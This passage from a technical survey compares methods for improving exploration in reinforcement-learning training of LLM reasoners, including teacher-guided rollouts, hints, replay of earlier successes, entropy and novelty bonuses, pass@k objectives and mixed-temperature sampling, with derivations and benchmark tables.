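Setting the denominator to 1 spares the trainer from computing the teacher's probabilities, which is awkward when the two models divide text into different tokens. The ratio is then just π, the policy's own probability for the token, and the push is proportional to π(1 − π). This is almost zero for the unfamiliar tokens that the model most needs to learn. Yan and colleagues found that the policy reinforced the teacher's tokens it already considered likely, and its entropy collapsed faster than in ordinary training. They therefore replace the ratio with

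$$f(\pi)=\frac{\pi}{\pi+0.1}$$

which changes the push to f′(π)π(1 − π). Supervised training, which simply makes the teacher's text more likely, gives a push of 1 − π.

| Policy's probability for the teacher's token | Without shaping | With shaping | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.9999 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.225 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.069 | 0.50 |
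| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.10 |

Shaping makes the updates strongest for tokens with a probability of around 10%. Tokens to which the policy assigns almost no probability still get very small updates, so LUFFY imitates the teacher selectively. Without shaping, the method improved quickly at first but ended at the same level as ordinary reinforcement learning.

LUFFY's main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 45,000 mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 50.1%, compared with 45.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data. On a set of problems too hard for Llama-3.1-8B, reward fell to zero with ordinary reinforcement learning but kept rising with LUFFY.

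In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) could not get LUFFY to train stably on very hard problems with human-written solutions. LUFFY may depend on answers that resemble the model's own style. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which has the model continue from the beginnings of very off-policy answers, uses LUFFY as a baseline. It also uses 0.1 for the constant in the shaping function, after testing three values.

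A teacher can also repair a failed answer instead of supplying a whole one. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recycling Failures*, use a model that scores individual steps to find the first error in a failed rollout. They keep the text before the error and let DeepSeek-R1 rewrite the rest. The policy's own text is trained with the usual clipped objective, and a separate term raises the likelihood of the teacher's text. They make repairs only when at least two rollouts in a group have failed, because repairing a single failure would leave the group with no failures and therefore no training signal. The policy's outputs were 13.5% more varied than with GRPO.

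### Hints after every attempt has failed

Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, let the policy write its own answer but give it a hint when it is stuck. GPT-4o wrote the hints from human solutions, with instructions to suggest concepts and a general approach without giving away the solution. The method, Guide, has these steps:

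1. Sample k rollouts on the plain prompt.
2. If at least one succeeds, continue as in ordinary GRPO. If all fail, add the hint to the prompt and sample k more.
3. Compute the advantages over the plain and guided rollouts together.
4. Compute the gradient on the plain prompt. For a guided rollout, the ratio compares the current probability of each token without the hint to its earlier probability with the hint.

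The hint disappears once a plain rollout succeeds, so the method needs no schedule for withdrawing help.

Two variations made training unstable. One computed the ratio's denominator from the plain prompt, which ignores the mismatch. The other kept clipping, and training diverged after about 50 updates. Nath and colleagues think clipping inflates the small ratios of guided answers. Another possible cause is that clipping removes the downward push from unlikely failures but leaves the upward push from successes, as the table of treatments shows.

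They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 94,000 mathematics problems and tested it without hints on seven benchmarks. Guide averaged 51.0% on pass@1, compared with 49.3% for GRPO and 47.9% for GRPO with zero-variance groups removed. On pass@16, it averaged 70.2%, compared with 67.1% and 66.4%. Most of the pass@16 gain over GRPO comes from solving five more problems on AIME 2025. A 32-billion-parameter model gained 3.4 points on pass@1 and 2.2 on pass@16. Guide samples twice as many rollouts for every unsolved prompt, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

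Performance depended heavily on when the trainer gave hints. When it gave them for every prompt, pass@1 fell to 41.0%, not far above the untrained model's 38.4%. Giving hints only when fewer than a quarter of the plain rollouts succeeded worked almost as well as giving them only when all had failed.

Nath and colleagues also calculate that the extra gain from guidance on a prompt is proportional to p(1 − p)^k, where p is the model's success rate without the hint. The gain is therefore zero if the model has no chance of solving the prompt unaided.

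### Starting from part of a solution

Qu and colleagues train on hinted prompts as separate problems. For each hard problem, they try beginnings of different lengths from a human solution and keep the shortest one from which the untrained model succeeds at least once. If none works, they use a random beginning covering less than a quarter of the solution. The training data contains equal numbers of plain problems and problems with these partial solutions attached.

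POPE computes each rollout's gradient using the prompt that produced it, so it needs no correction for the hint. The hint, a partial solution, stays in half the prompts throughout training. The model must learn to do without it by training on the plain versions of those prompts at the same time.

The experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 256 problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. The scores below are for these training problems, attempted without help.

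| Training method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| GRPO | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO with partial solutions (POPE) | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| GRPO with 1,000 easy problems added | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| POPE with 1,000 easy problems added | 14.0% | 36.4% |

Ordinary GRPO also learned to solve many of these problems, so they were not impossible for the model. POPE added about ten points of coverage and preserved performance on the hard problems when the data also contained many easy ones. The gains were smaller on new problems, where pass@16 rose from 81.4% to 82.6% on AIME 2025 and from 63.8% to 67.5% on HMMT 2025, another competition.

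Learning to finish a partial solution can also help a model solve problems from scratch. Qu and colleagues suggest this happens because the model often restates or rechecks the early steps as it continues, and so practises from positions it could also reach unaided. They tested this by telling the model not to repeat or refer to the partial solution. The model then solved more problems when given a partial solution but fewer without one, which supports the explanation.

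### Hints that give away the answer

A hint can make a problem so easy that the model earns the reward without learning anything useful. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts*, observed this with hints that contained parts of the solution. Training reward rose quickly, while accuracy on MATH-500 stagnated. Their method, HINT, gives the model only a general strategy. Like Guide, it adds the hint when all plain rollouts have failed and computes the gradient on the original prompt. It also gives less weight to groups whose token probabilities change too much or too unevenly.

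The HINT experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 mathematics problems. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 39.9% with GRPO, 42.1% with strategy hints added and 42.9% with the full HINT method. BREAD, which starts rollouts from parts of a reference solution, reached 39.9%. Strategy hints did better than partial solutions in this comparison, but BREAD and HINT also differ in ways other than the content of the help they give.

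*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) isolated the problem in a simulation. Each hard problem required four decisions, and the initial policy did not favor the correct choice in any of them. The reference solution was wrong for three of the eight types of hard decision, and its full text revealed the final answer.

| Training method | Accuracy on new hard problems, without hints |
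|---|---|
| GRPO without help | 0.0% |
| Supervised training on the flawed reference, plus RL | 12.8% |
| Full reference always shown | about 1%, the level of chance |
| Gradual hints, keeping only successful answers (RGPO) | 99.5% |

When the model could see the full reference, it learned to copy the final answer and could not solve problems without the reference. RGPO reveals the reference in segments, as a hint. If the model never solves a given problem during one pass through the data, RGPO shows one more segment for that problem in the next pass, and if the model does solve it, RGPO shows one fewer. With four plain rollouts, the hint shrinks on average once the plain success rate exceeds about 16%.

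RGPO keeps a guided answer only if it scores higher than every plain rollout, then uses supervised training on the original prompt to make that answer more likely. Because this training ignores the importance ratio, it can raise the answer's probability sharply, and it relies on the checker to reject bad answers. In the simulation, RGPO accepted an average of only 7.4 guided answers per run. These were enough because the same decisions recurred across problems, so the model could learn from ordinary sampling after the first few successes.

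The results on a real model are harder to interpret. Phan and colleagues report an average of 26.8% for RGPO on Qwen2.5-3B across four mathematics benchmarks, against 19.7% for GRPO and 21.8% for HINT. But Wang and colleagues report 29.0% for GRPO and 33.8% for HINT with the same model and benchmarks, and both papers give identical scores for the untrained model. RGPO trained for fewer passes than HINT, but the baseline scores differ between the papers by more than RGPO's reported improvement.

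*ADHint* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the model part of a teacher's answer as a hint, and makes the hint longer when more plain rollouts fail. It trains on the hint's tokens as well as the model's continuation. If one group simply mixes plain and guided rollouts, most successes come from the guided ones. In a test of this mix, the reward of guided rollouts kept rising while that of plain rollouts collapsed.

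ADHint therefore rescales the advantages. Suppose there are equal numbers of plain and guided rollouts, and a quarter of the plain ones and three quarters of the guided ones succeed. ADHint multiplies the advantage by 2 for plain successes, 0.67 for guided successes, 0.5 for plain failures and 1.5 for guided failures. It also leaves the hint's tokens out of the update when the advantage is negative, since the hint is presumably correct.

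Whether a hint helps therefore depends only partly on how much of the solution it contains. POPE shows the model solution steps and still improves results on prompts without hints, while Guide's strategy hints did harm when they were always present. A hint seems to work if the model still has to do most of the reasoning to earn the reward and also trains without the hint.

### The model's own earlier successes

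A model may solve a hard problem once and then fail it for the rest of training. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse*, store such successes and use them when they are needed. Their method, AR3PO, works like this:

1. Sample four rollouts for a prompt. If none succeeds, sample four more.
2. If all eight fail, look for an earlier correct answer to the same prompt. If there is one, put it in place of one of the failures and recompute the advantages.
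3. Update on the original prompt, using one of two rules. The first trains on the whole group and computes the old answer's ratio as if the current policy had just written it. The second trains only on the seven current failures.
4. Store any new correct answers.

The reused answer gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each failure gets −0.38. Under the second rule, the old success only makes the current failures less likely, and the model never trains on the old answer's text. This resembles experiments by Chen and colleagues in which penalizing all-wrong groups raised pass@256. Reuse stops automatically when the model solves the prompt again.

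The researchers compared both rules with direct replay, which divides each token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the older policy. These ratios can become extreme as the policy changes. All runs used about 14,000 training problems. Scores are average single-attempt accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Rollouts per update |
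|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.2% | 4,096 |
| DAPO | 42.9% | 12,288 |
| AR3PO, direct replay | 41.8% | – |
| AR3PO, ratio from the current policy | 42.8% | – |
| AR3PO, training only on the failures | 43.1% | about 2,900 |

The differences in accuracy are small. AR3PO's clearer benefit is that it matched DAPO with less than a quarter of the rollouts. Most of that reduction comes from sampling 512 prompts per update, as GRPO does, instead of DAPO's 1,536. Stopping early on easy prompts further reduces the number of rollouts from 4,096 to about 2,900. After the first pass through the data, AR3PO reused an answer for about 10% of prompts. The share of prompts without a single success fell from about 30% to below 20% with AR3PO but stayed near 30% with GRPO.

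Old answers can become a poor match for the policy as it changes. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead reuses an earlier policy. Its method, EAPO, first trains a model with DAPO, then restarts from the same base model with the trained model as an adviser. In one of the 16 rollouts per prompt, the adviser replaces a token when the new policy assigns that token a much higher probability than the adviser does. The new policy then continues from the replacement.

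EAPO discards the assisted rollout if it fails. Otherwise it computes one ratio for the whole answer. The ratio's denominator is a mixture of the two policies, weighted by the share of replaced tokens. The assistance stops after 60 updates. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B learned faster and reached higher accuracy with EAPO than with DAPO. But the adviser needs a full training run, so the method saves computation only if a trained adviser already exists.

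### Why a rare solution disappears

Reuse can also keep a model from forgetting alternative solutions. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark whose problems have several correct solutions. One task is to colour a graph so that no neighbouring points share a colour. The checker identifies whether an answer is correct and which solution it contains, so two wordings of the same solution count as one.

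A mode is a distinct solution to a problem, and diversity is measured as the probability that two correct answers to the same problem use different modes. Solution mode collapse is a fall in this probability during training. It occurred in 14 of 15 comparisons with Qwen2.5-3B. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 programming problems in more than one way. In the most extreme case, training reduced that number to 22.

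Their explanation uses a simplified policy in which each mode b has its own logit and probability π_b. The chance that a group of G rollouts contains mode b is at most Gπ_b, so it shrinks as π_b shrinks.

An answer Y changes the mode's logit in proportion to 1 − π_b if it uses the mode and −π_b if it does not. The first happens with probability π_b and the second with probability 1 − π_b, so the average size of the change, ignoring its sign, is 2π_b(1 − π_b). If no advantage is larger than B, the lemma follows:

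$$\mathbb{E}\,|\text{update to the logit of }b|\le 2B\,\pi_b(1-\pi_b)$$

As a mode becomes rare, the model samples it less and changes its logit less. The most common correct solution increases its lead because logits rise in proportion to probability, as in Yao and colleagues' calculation.

Replay breaks this cycle. d'Aliberti and colleagues store the first correct answer they find for each mode and add a supervised loss that gives every stored mode equal weight. With m stored modes and a replay weight of λ, the loss pushes a mode's logit by

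$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{m}-\pi_b\right)$$

The push is strongest when the mode has almost vanished.

| Probability of the mode | Chance that a group of 16 contains it | Largest average update from new rollouts (B = 1) | Push from replay (four stored modes, λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 15% | 0.020 | 0.24 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.0002 | 0.25 |

They also prove that no stored mode's probability can fall to zero in this model if the set of stored modes is fixed. The proof ignores clipping and assumes that changing one mode's logit doesn't change the others, which isn't true of a language model.

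The experiments trained models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on five kinds of problem. The baseline was Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. The control runs in the table show whether additional ordinary sampling could have achieved the same result. Scores are for new problems.

| Training method | Pass@8 | Chance that two correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|
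| Dr. GRPO, 16 rollouts, 8 passes | 44.4% | 0.4% |
| The same with 12 passes | 43.4% | 1.3% |
| The same with 24 rollouts | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| Replay of the first success only | 70.7% | 21.8% |
| Replay of every mode found | 74.8% and 79.6% in two sets of runs | about 37% |

Sampling 50% more rollouts made almost no difference, while replay improved both measures and added about 1% to the running time. Replaying a single success per problem produced most of the gain in pass@8, probably because ordinary training had so little to learn from. In the programming task, only 1.5% of its updates contained any reward signal. Replay supplies a signal even when every new rollout fails. Storing several modes mattered more for diversity.

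These experiments used small models and problems with a clearly defined list of solutions. It is much harder to decide whether two mathematical proofs count as different. Replay also preserves only what sampling has already found, so finding a solution for the first time still depends on the rollouts or on outside help.

### Imitation or exploration

If a stronger model or a human supplies the successful answer, the policy may be imitating rather than exploring. If so, supervised training on the same solutions would be a simpler way to get the same result. Several studies compared the two methods. All scores in the table are single-attempt accuracy without hints. POPE's scores are for the hard training problems, and the others are benchmark averages.

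| Method and base model | Ordinary RL | Supervised training | Supervised training, then RL | With added or guided rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUFFY, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.5% | 44.1% | 48.2% | 50.1% |
| Guide, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3% | 40.4% | – | 51.0% |
| HINT, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.9% | 37.3% | – | 42.9% |
| ADHint, Qwen2.5-VL-7B (images and text) | 56.5% | 36.5% | 44.3% | 58.6% |
| POPE, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 13.6% | 2.0% | – | 15.5% |

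The gains remain without hints, and every method did better than supervised training alone. The same pattern holds for coverage, measured by pass@16. Guide raised its base model's pass@16 from 58.1% to 70.2%, while supervised training lowered it to 53.8%. On POPE's hard problems, pass@16 was 42.5% with POPE and 12.4% with supervised training.

Supervised training on short human solutions is a weak baseline, however, because the solutions look nothing like the long reasoning these models produce. Supervised training on a strong model's answers, followed by reinforcement learning, is a fairer comparison. LUFFY beat this combination by only 1.9 points in mathematics, though it used 59% as much computing time. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, LUFFY scored 57.8%, the combination 44.8%, and ordinary reinforcement learning 57.3%. LUFFY therefore avoided the damage that supervised training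 did to other abilities, but improved them little compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

ADHint's lead depends on the measure. Its average score over eight attempts per question was 59.2%, compared with 58.5% for supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. In the same study, LUFFY scored 44.3% on the measure in the table, 12 points below GRPO. Adding outside answers can hurt performance when the method doesn't suit the model or the task.

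The objection is strongest against LUFFY, because the teacher has done all the searching for the answer it contributes. Early in training, the policy's own answers also move toward the teacher's in length. A hint gives the policy a better starting point for exploration, but the policy still has to find the rest of the solution, and the reward selects among its attempts. Replaying the model's own answers explores nothing new, but it keeps earlier discoveries available.

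All of these methods that use outside help require a person or another model to have already found at least part of the solution. LUFFY needs a teacher that can solve the problem, and POPE needs a written solution. Guide uses only strategy hints, but GPT-4o wrote them with access to the human solutions. These experiments do not test whether hints written without knowing the answer would help a model as much.

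## Sampling design compared with exploration terms in the reward or loss

Temperature, group size, prompt selection and guided rollouts all change what the model generates. Engineers can instead leave the sampling alone and add an exploration bonus to the reward or the loss. A simple argument suggests that sampling design matters more:

1. Only sampled rollouts receive a direct reward signal.
2. The standard reward does not pay for novelty.
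3. Sampling design determines which rollouts appear.
4. Exploration in GRPO therefore lies mainly in sampling design.

### Rewards reach only sampled rollouts

A checker can score only answers that the model has written, so this premise is true by construction. But an update also changes the probability of answers that no rollout contained, both on the same problem and on every other problem, because the model uses the same weights for all of them.

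Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that GRPO training on questions a model had solved also narrowed its answers to questions it had never solved. They counted the different final answers the model gave to each training question during GRPO and compared this with the base model's count over the same number of attempts. The unsolved questions produced only zero-variance groups, so the reward provided no training signal for them, yet the model's answers to them became less varied than the base model's. The base model eventually solved more of the training questions.

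### The standard reward favours common solutions

The 0-or-1 reward is the same for a familiar solution and a new one, but GRPO's updates favour what the model already does often, as Yao and colleagues' calculation showed. Jin and colleagues derive the effect of a single group. If correct methods a and b appear n_a and n_b times and each success has an advantage of A⁺, then in a simplified policy with one logit per method and a learning rate of η, the log-odds of a over b change by

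$$\eta A^{+}(n_a-n_b)$$

Suppose four of eight rollouts succeed, three with a common method and one with a rare one. Each success has an advantage of +1, so the log-odds shift by 2η toward the common method. The standard objective therefore works against novelty unless something else corrects for it.

### Sampling design acts on a changing policy

Sampling design does not determine the rollouts by itself. A training run is a loop:

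$$B_n\sim S(\pi_n),\qquad \pi_{n+1}=U(\pi_n,B_n)$$

Here π_n is the policy before update n, S is the sampling design, B_n is the batch of rollouts, and U is the update, which includes the reward and the loss. Each batch depends on both the policy and the sampling design.

Pretraining produces the first policy and determines most of what S can draw from it. A temperature high enough to make a one-in-a-billion solution common would also make nonsense common, and only outside help such as a hint adds information that the policy lacks. The updates produce the later policies. If skills carry over between problems, as they did in the key-and-hammer puzzle, the model may show a new behaviour on one problem because it learned that behaviour on another.

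A change to the reward or the loss changes U, which comes after the batch B_n has been sampled, so it can first affect which outputs the model samples in B_{n+1}. This applies to novelty bonuses, entropy terms, clipping limits and pass@k objectives.

An exploration term that acts only through later samples can still have a large effect. Suppose a term raises the log-odds of a rare method by 0.01 at each update. After 500 updates, the odds are about 148 times higher, and a method that began at 0.1% has reached 13%. Raising the temperature helps immediately, but its effect does not build up in this way. The argument therefore shows that sampling design controls exploration within a single update, but not over a whole run. Only experiments can determine whether sampling design or the added term matters more over a whole run.

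### Changes to the loss: entropy and clipping

An entropy bonus adds the average entropy of the next-token distributions to GRPO's objective:

$$J_{\text{ent}}(\theta)=J(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[H_{i,t}\big]$$

where H_{i,t} is the entropy at token t of rollout i and λ sets the strength of the bonus. Its gradient on the logit of token v is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_v}=-\pi(v)\big(\log\pi(v)+H\big)$$

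For three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, the bonus gives pushes of −0.23, +0.18 and +0.04. It raises unlikely tokens even if no rollout contained them, which the reward can't do directly. But it acts only at points that some rollout reached, and it gives the rarest token a small push.

The bonus also ignores correctness. Jin and colleagues split the entropy of whole answers Y into three parts:

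$$H(Y)=H_b(p)+p\,H(Y\mid\text{correct})+(1-p)\,H(Y\mid\text{wrong})$$

H_b(p) is the uncertainty about whether an answer succeeds. When a problem's success rate is 2%, variety among wrong answers counts 49 times as much as variety among correct ones. This may help explain why entropy and KL terms helped on easy problems but destabilized training on hard ones in Cheng and colleagues' *IsoCompute Playbook*.

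Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, count only correct answers. Their method, VEPO, adds a quantity they call effective entropy:

$$H_{\text{eff}}=-\sum_{o} r(o)\,\pi(o)\log\pi(o)$$

where r(o) is 1 for a correct answer o and 0 for a wrong one. The term pushes each correct answer up with a weight of −1 − log π(o), so less likely answers get a stronger push. It also favours length, because a long answer has a low probability even when its method is ordinary. At an average token probability of 90%, a 500-token answer has a weight of about 52 and a 1,000-token answer about 104.

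They trained two distilled models with eight rollouts per prompt and averaged the results over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training method | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B pass@32 | 7B accuracy | 7B pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.4% | 70.1% | 58.9% | 77.2% |
| GRPO with ordinary entropy bonus | 48.7% | 69.5% | 59.2% | 76.9% |
| GRPO with effective entropy (VEPO) | 50.6% | 71.6% | 61.1% | 78.5% |

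The ordinary bonus barely changed accuracy and slightly lowered coverage. VEPO improved accuracy over GRPO by 1.9 to 2.4 points in each of three paired training runs per model size. Fu and colleagues also compared the strategies used in correct answers to 441 problems, taking eight correct answers per problem from each 7B model. An automatic grouping, checked against human judgments, found 2.31 strategies per problem with GRPO and 2.68 with VEPO. A change to the loss can therefore increase useful variety without changing the sampling rules.

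Raising the upper clipping limit is a less direct way to protect rare tokens. DAPO keeps the lower limit at 0.8 but raises the upper one from 1.2 to 1.28, so a token in a successful rollout that starts at 1% probability can reach 1.28% before clipping takes effect, instead of 1.2%. At the maximum rate, rising from 1% to 10% takes 10 rounds of sampling instead of 13. The change helps only tokens that have already appeared in a successful rollout, and it has no effect if each round has a single update. In DAPO's ablation, it added two points.

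### Changes to the reward: novelty bonuses

Counting how often a model has tried each solution is hard when two solutions can differ in wording alone. Song and colleagues count final answers instead. On their training questions, the base models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, even with many attempts. If N(x, a) is the number of times the model has given answer a to question x, the bonus is

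$$b(x,a)=\min\left\{1,\sqrt{\frac{1}{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

They add it to the advantage with an adjustable weight. They also exclude the final answer's tokens from the update, so the model can't get the bonus just by writing unusual numbers at the end.

This bonus helped the models solve more training questions but did not consistently improve test results. The model receives a bonus of 0.71 for giving the same wrong answer a second time, even though a wrong answer in mathematics stays wrong and repeating it reveals nothing new. Song and colleagues suspect that repeated visits to wrong answers hurt generalization. They got better test results by subtracting a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the result is positive until an answer's fourth appearance and negative after it.

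With this change, the model can learn from a group in which every rollout fails. Suppose the model has answered "12" forty times and "15" once, and both are wrong. GRPO alone gives both answers an advantage of zero. The adjusted bonus is −0.34 for "12" and +0.5 for "15", so training steers the model away from the answer that has failed repeatedly. Independent sampling does not take past answers into account at any temperature.

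Another version penalizes repetition within the current group:

$$b_i=-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf{1}[a_i=a_j]$$

On unsolved questions, a model trained with this penalty averaged 5.4 different answers in eight attempts, compared with 4.8 for GRPO and 4.9 for the adjusted count bonus. On solved questions, all three averaged about 2.3. Across three training seeds, the adjusted bonus and the penalty both beat GRPO at nearly every k up to 32. Counting answers can't reward a second method of reaching the same answer, which limits the approach because most mathematics problems have only one correct final answer.

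A bonus on the model's internal representations could distinguish two routes. The usual form in reinforcement learning is

$$b(\phi)=\sqrt{\phi^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi},\qquad \Lambda=cI+\sum_j\phi_j\phi_j^{\top}$$

where φ is a vector that represents the new rollout, the sum runs over earlier ones, I is the identity matrix and c is a small constant. The bonus is large when φ points in a direction that earlier rollouts rarely took. If every answer had its own separate direction, the formula would reduce to 1/√(N + c), which is almost the count bonus. Tuyls and colleagues developed a bonus based on representations for language models, and its results appear below in a comparison with guided sampling.

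### Pass@k objectives

A trainer can also optimize pass@k itself. For one prompt with success rate p, the gradient is

$$\nabla\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]=k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

With rewards of 0 or 1, the gradient of a pass@k objective is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a number that, for a given k, depends only on the prompt's success rate. At k = 4, this multiplier is 0.5 for a prompt with a 50% success rate and 3.8 for one with a 2% rate. Averaged over many samples, the objective therefore gives hard prompts more weight, but it doesn't favour one correct method over another on the same prompt.

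Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, derive an advantage for each rollout. They take every possible selection of k rollouts from the group and record the best reward in each. The advantage of rollout i is the average for selections that include i minus the average for selections that leave it out. For a group of eight, the formula gives these values:

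| Correct rollouts | Advantage of each success, GRPO | Advantage of each success, pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – |
| 1 | 2.65 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 5 or more | 0.77 or less | 0 |

Once five rollouts succeed, any four must include a success, so the prompt stops affecting the model. This protects against the overtraining on solved prompts that Chen and colleagues described. But a group without a success still gives no signal, so the objective can't produce a first success.

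On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Takashiro and colleagues' method improved average pass@256 across five benchmarks by 5.2% relative to PKPO, an earlier pass@k method. It also outperformed GRPO and a method that adds entropy to the advantage.

### When a novelty reward fails to produce exploration

A bonus can work as designed and still lead to little learning. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove this for a machine with an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. An agent starts by choosing one of two permanent modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then switches off a display. Play keeps the display on, showing random digits and colours that follow a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

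Inspection is strictly more informative, because an agent that inspected could simulate the display, but an agent that played can't recover the missing fact. Yet a count-based bonus leads the agent to play whenever it collects the bonus for at least 64 steps, because the display keeps producing varied observations. Rewards for surprising observations and for influence over future observations also lead the agent to play.

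Rewarding changes in belief works better, but the result depends on how the change is measured. Suppose there are four unknown bits, with 16 equally likely combinations. One option reveals all four bits at once, and another reveals three of them one at a time. If the reward is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities, learning all four at once earns 15/16 + 15/16 = 1.875. Each single bit earns 1, so the less informative option earns 3. Rewarding the expected reduction in entropy avoids this error, because learning four bits reduces entropy more than learning three, whether they are revealed together or one at a time. Viteri and colleagues prove that this reward always ranks a strictly more informative strategy higher if there are finitely many possible worlds, each with some prior probability, and the agent adds up its rewards without discounting.

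These results apply to strategies that maximize the bonus perfectly, and the proofs don't show how often language-model training goes wrong in this way. But an entropy bonus has the same weakness in principle, because varied nonsense raises entropy just as varied solutions do.

### Different credit for the same number of rollouts

The strongest evidence against the sampling argument comes from a method that leaves the sampling rules untouched. Jin and colleagues call it ExPPO. It measures how surprising each rollout is, as the average negative log-probability of its tokens, and compares this with the rest of the group to get a score u between −1 and 1. It then adjusts the advantage:

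$$\hat A_i=A_i+\lambda\,|A_i|\,g_i\,u_i$$

If a share ρ of the group succeeds, g is 1 − ρ for surprising rollouts and ρ for unsurprising ones. A final rescaling keeps the group's total credit about the same. Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed, with scores of +0.8 and −0.5, and λ is 0.5. GRPO gives both an advantage of 1.73. Before rescaling, ExPPO gives the surprising success 2.25 and the unsurprising one 1.62.

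All the methods below trained Qwen2.5-7B for 900 updates with 16 rollouts per prompt. The coverage scores allow 4 to 16 attempts per problem, depending on the benchmark.

| Training method | Coverage, four maths tests | Coverage, four other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 76.0% |
| GRPO | 38.1% | 59.5% |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 41.1% | 67.7% |
| F-GRPO | 43.7% | 74.4% |
| ExPPO | 46.1% | 77.0% |

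Changing only the credit raised maths coverage by eight points over GRPO. But ExPPO barely exceeded the untrained model, so most of its advantage over GRPO comes from keeping abilities that GRPO lost. Each method's scores also come from a single training run, tested with three random seeds.

A second test shows more directly that ExPPO keeps alternative answers available. The model made 128 attempts at each of 64 coin problems, all of which have several correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B found 4.2 different correct answers per problem after ExPPO, 1.8 after GRPO and 1.9 with an entropy bonus. On the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy on the coin problems was 98.4% after GRPO and 97.7% after ExPPO, but 0.02% with the entropy bonus.

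ExPPO can only reinforce solutions that appear in a group, but it can keep a rare solution likely enough to appear again, so ExPPO partly determines later samples.

### TGRL: a hot group with a cold reference

The most direct comparison of temperature with an entropy bonus comes from Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TGRL*, published in September 2026. Their method, temperature-grouped reinforcement learning, mixes temperatures within each group:

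1. For each prompt, sample one cold rollout at T = 0.3 and three hot ones at T = 1.2.
2. Calculate the advantages from all four rewards.
3. Update the model on the three hot rollouts only, computing their probabilities at T = 1.2.
4. Within each hot rollout, give more weight to tokens whose probabilities differ most between the two temperatures.

The first 20 updates use only the higher temperature and ordinary advantages.

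The cold rollout serves as a reference. If all three hot rollouts succeed and the cold one fails, each hot rollout gets an advantage of +0.58. If all three hot rollouts fail and the cold one succeeds, each hot rollout gets −0.58. Without the cold rollout, the rewards in both groups would have zero variance. Lin and colleagues describe the difference in average reward between hot and cold rollouts as an estimate of the gain from exploring. This estimate is very noisy for any one prompt. With one cold and three hot rollouts and a success rate of 50% at both temperatures, its standard error is 58 percentage points.

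The main experiments used four rollouts per prompt for every method. The scores are average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 62.7% |
| GRPO at T = 0.3 | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| GRPO at T = 1.2 | 67.0% | 66.2% |
| GRPO with entropy bonus, weight 0.0001 | 67.8% | – |
| GRPO with entropy bonus, weight 0.001 | 66.7% | – |
| TAMPO | 68.0% | – |
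| TGRL without token weighting | 68.2% | 67.8% |
| TGRL | 69.4% | 70.2% |

TAMPO adapts a single temperature for all prompts as training proceeds. It did slightly better than the best entropy bonus, and TGRL did better than both. But most of the improvement over the untrained 14B model came from ordinary GRPO, which added 6.2 points, while TGRL added another 2.4. This fits the objection that pretraining supplies most of what later sampling can find.

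Sampling explains only part of TGRL's lead. Raising the temperature from T = 0.3 to T = 1.2 is the only step that changes sampling alone, and it added 0.5 points at 14B and 1.1 at 32B. Including the cold reference added another 1.2 and 1.6 points, but it also changes the advantages and removes one rollout from the update. Weighting the tokens, which changes only credit assignment, added 1.2 and 2.4 points. At 32B, this weighting accounts for more than half of TGRL's advantage over GRPO.

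For the temperature sweep, Lin and colleagues trained a 4B model for 150 updates with the cold temperature fixed at 0.3. The score is the sum of the model's AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 results, each from 0 to 1.

| Hot temperature | Best score | Score after 150 updates | First update at 0.94 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.808 | 0.758 | never |
| 1.0 | 0.942 | 0.900 | 140 |
| 1.2 | 0.963 | 0.933 | 70 |
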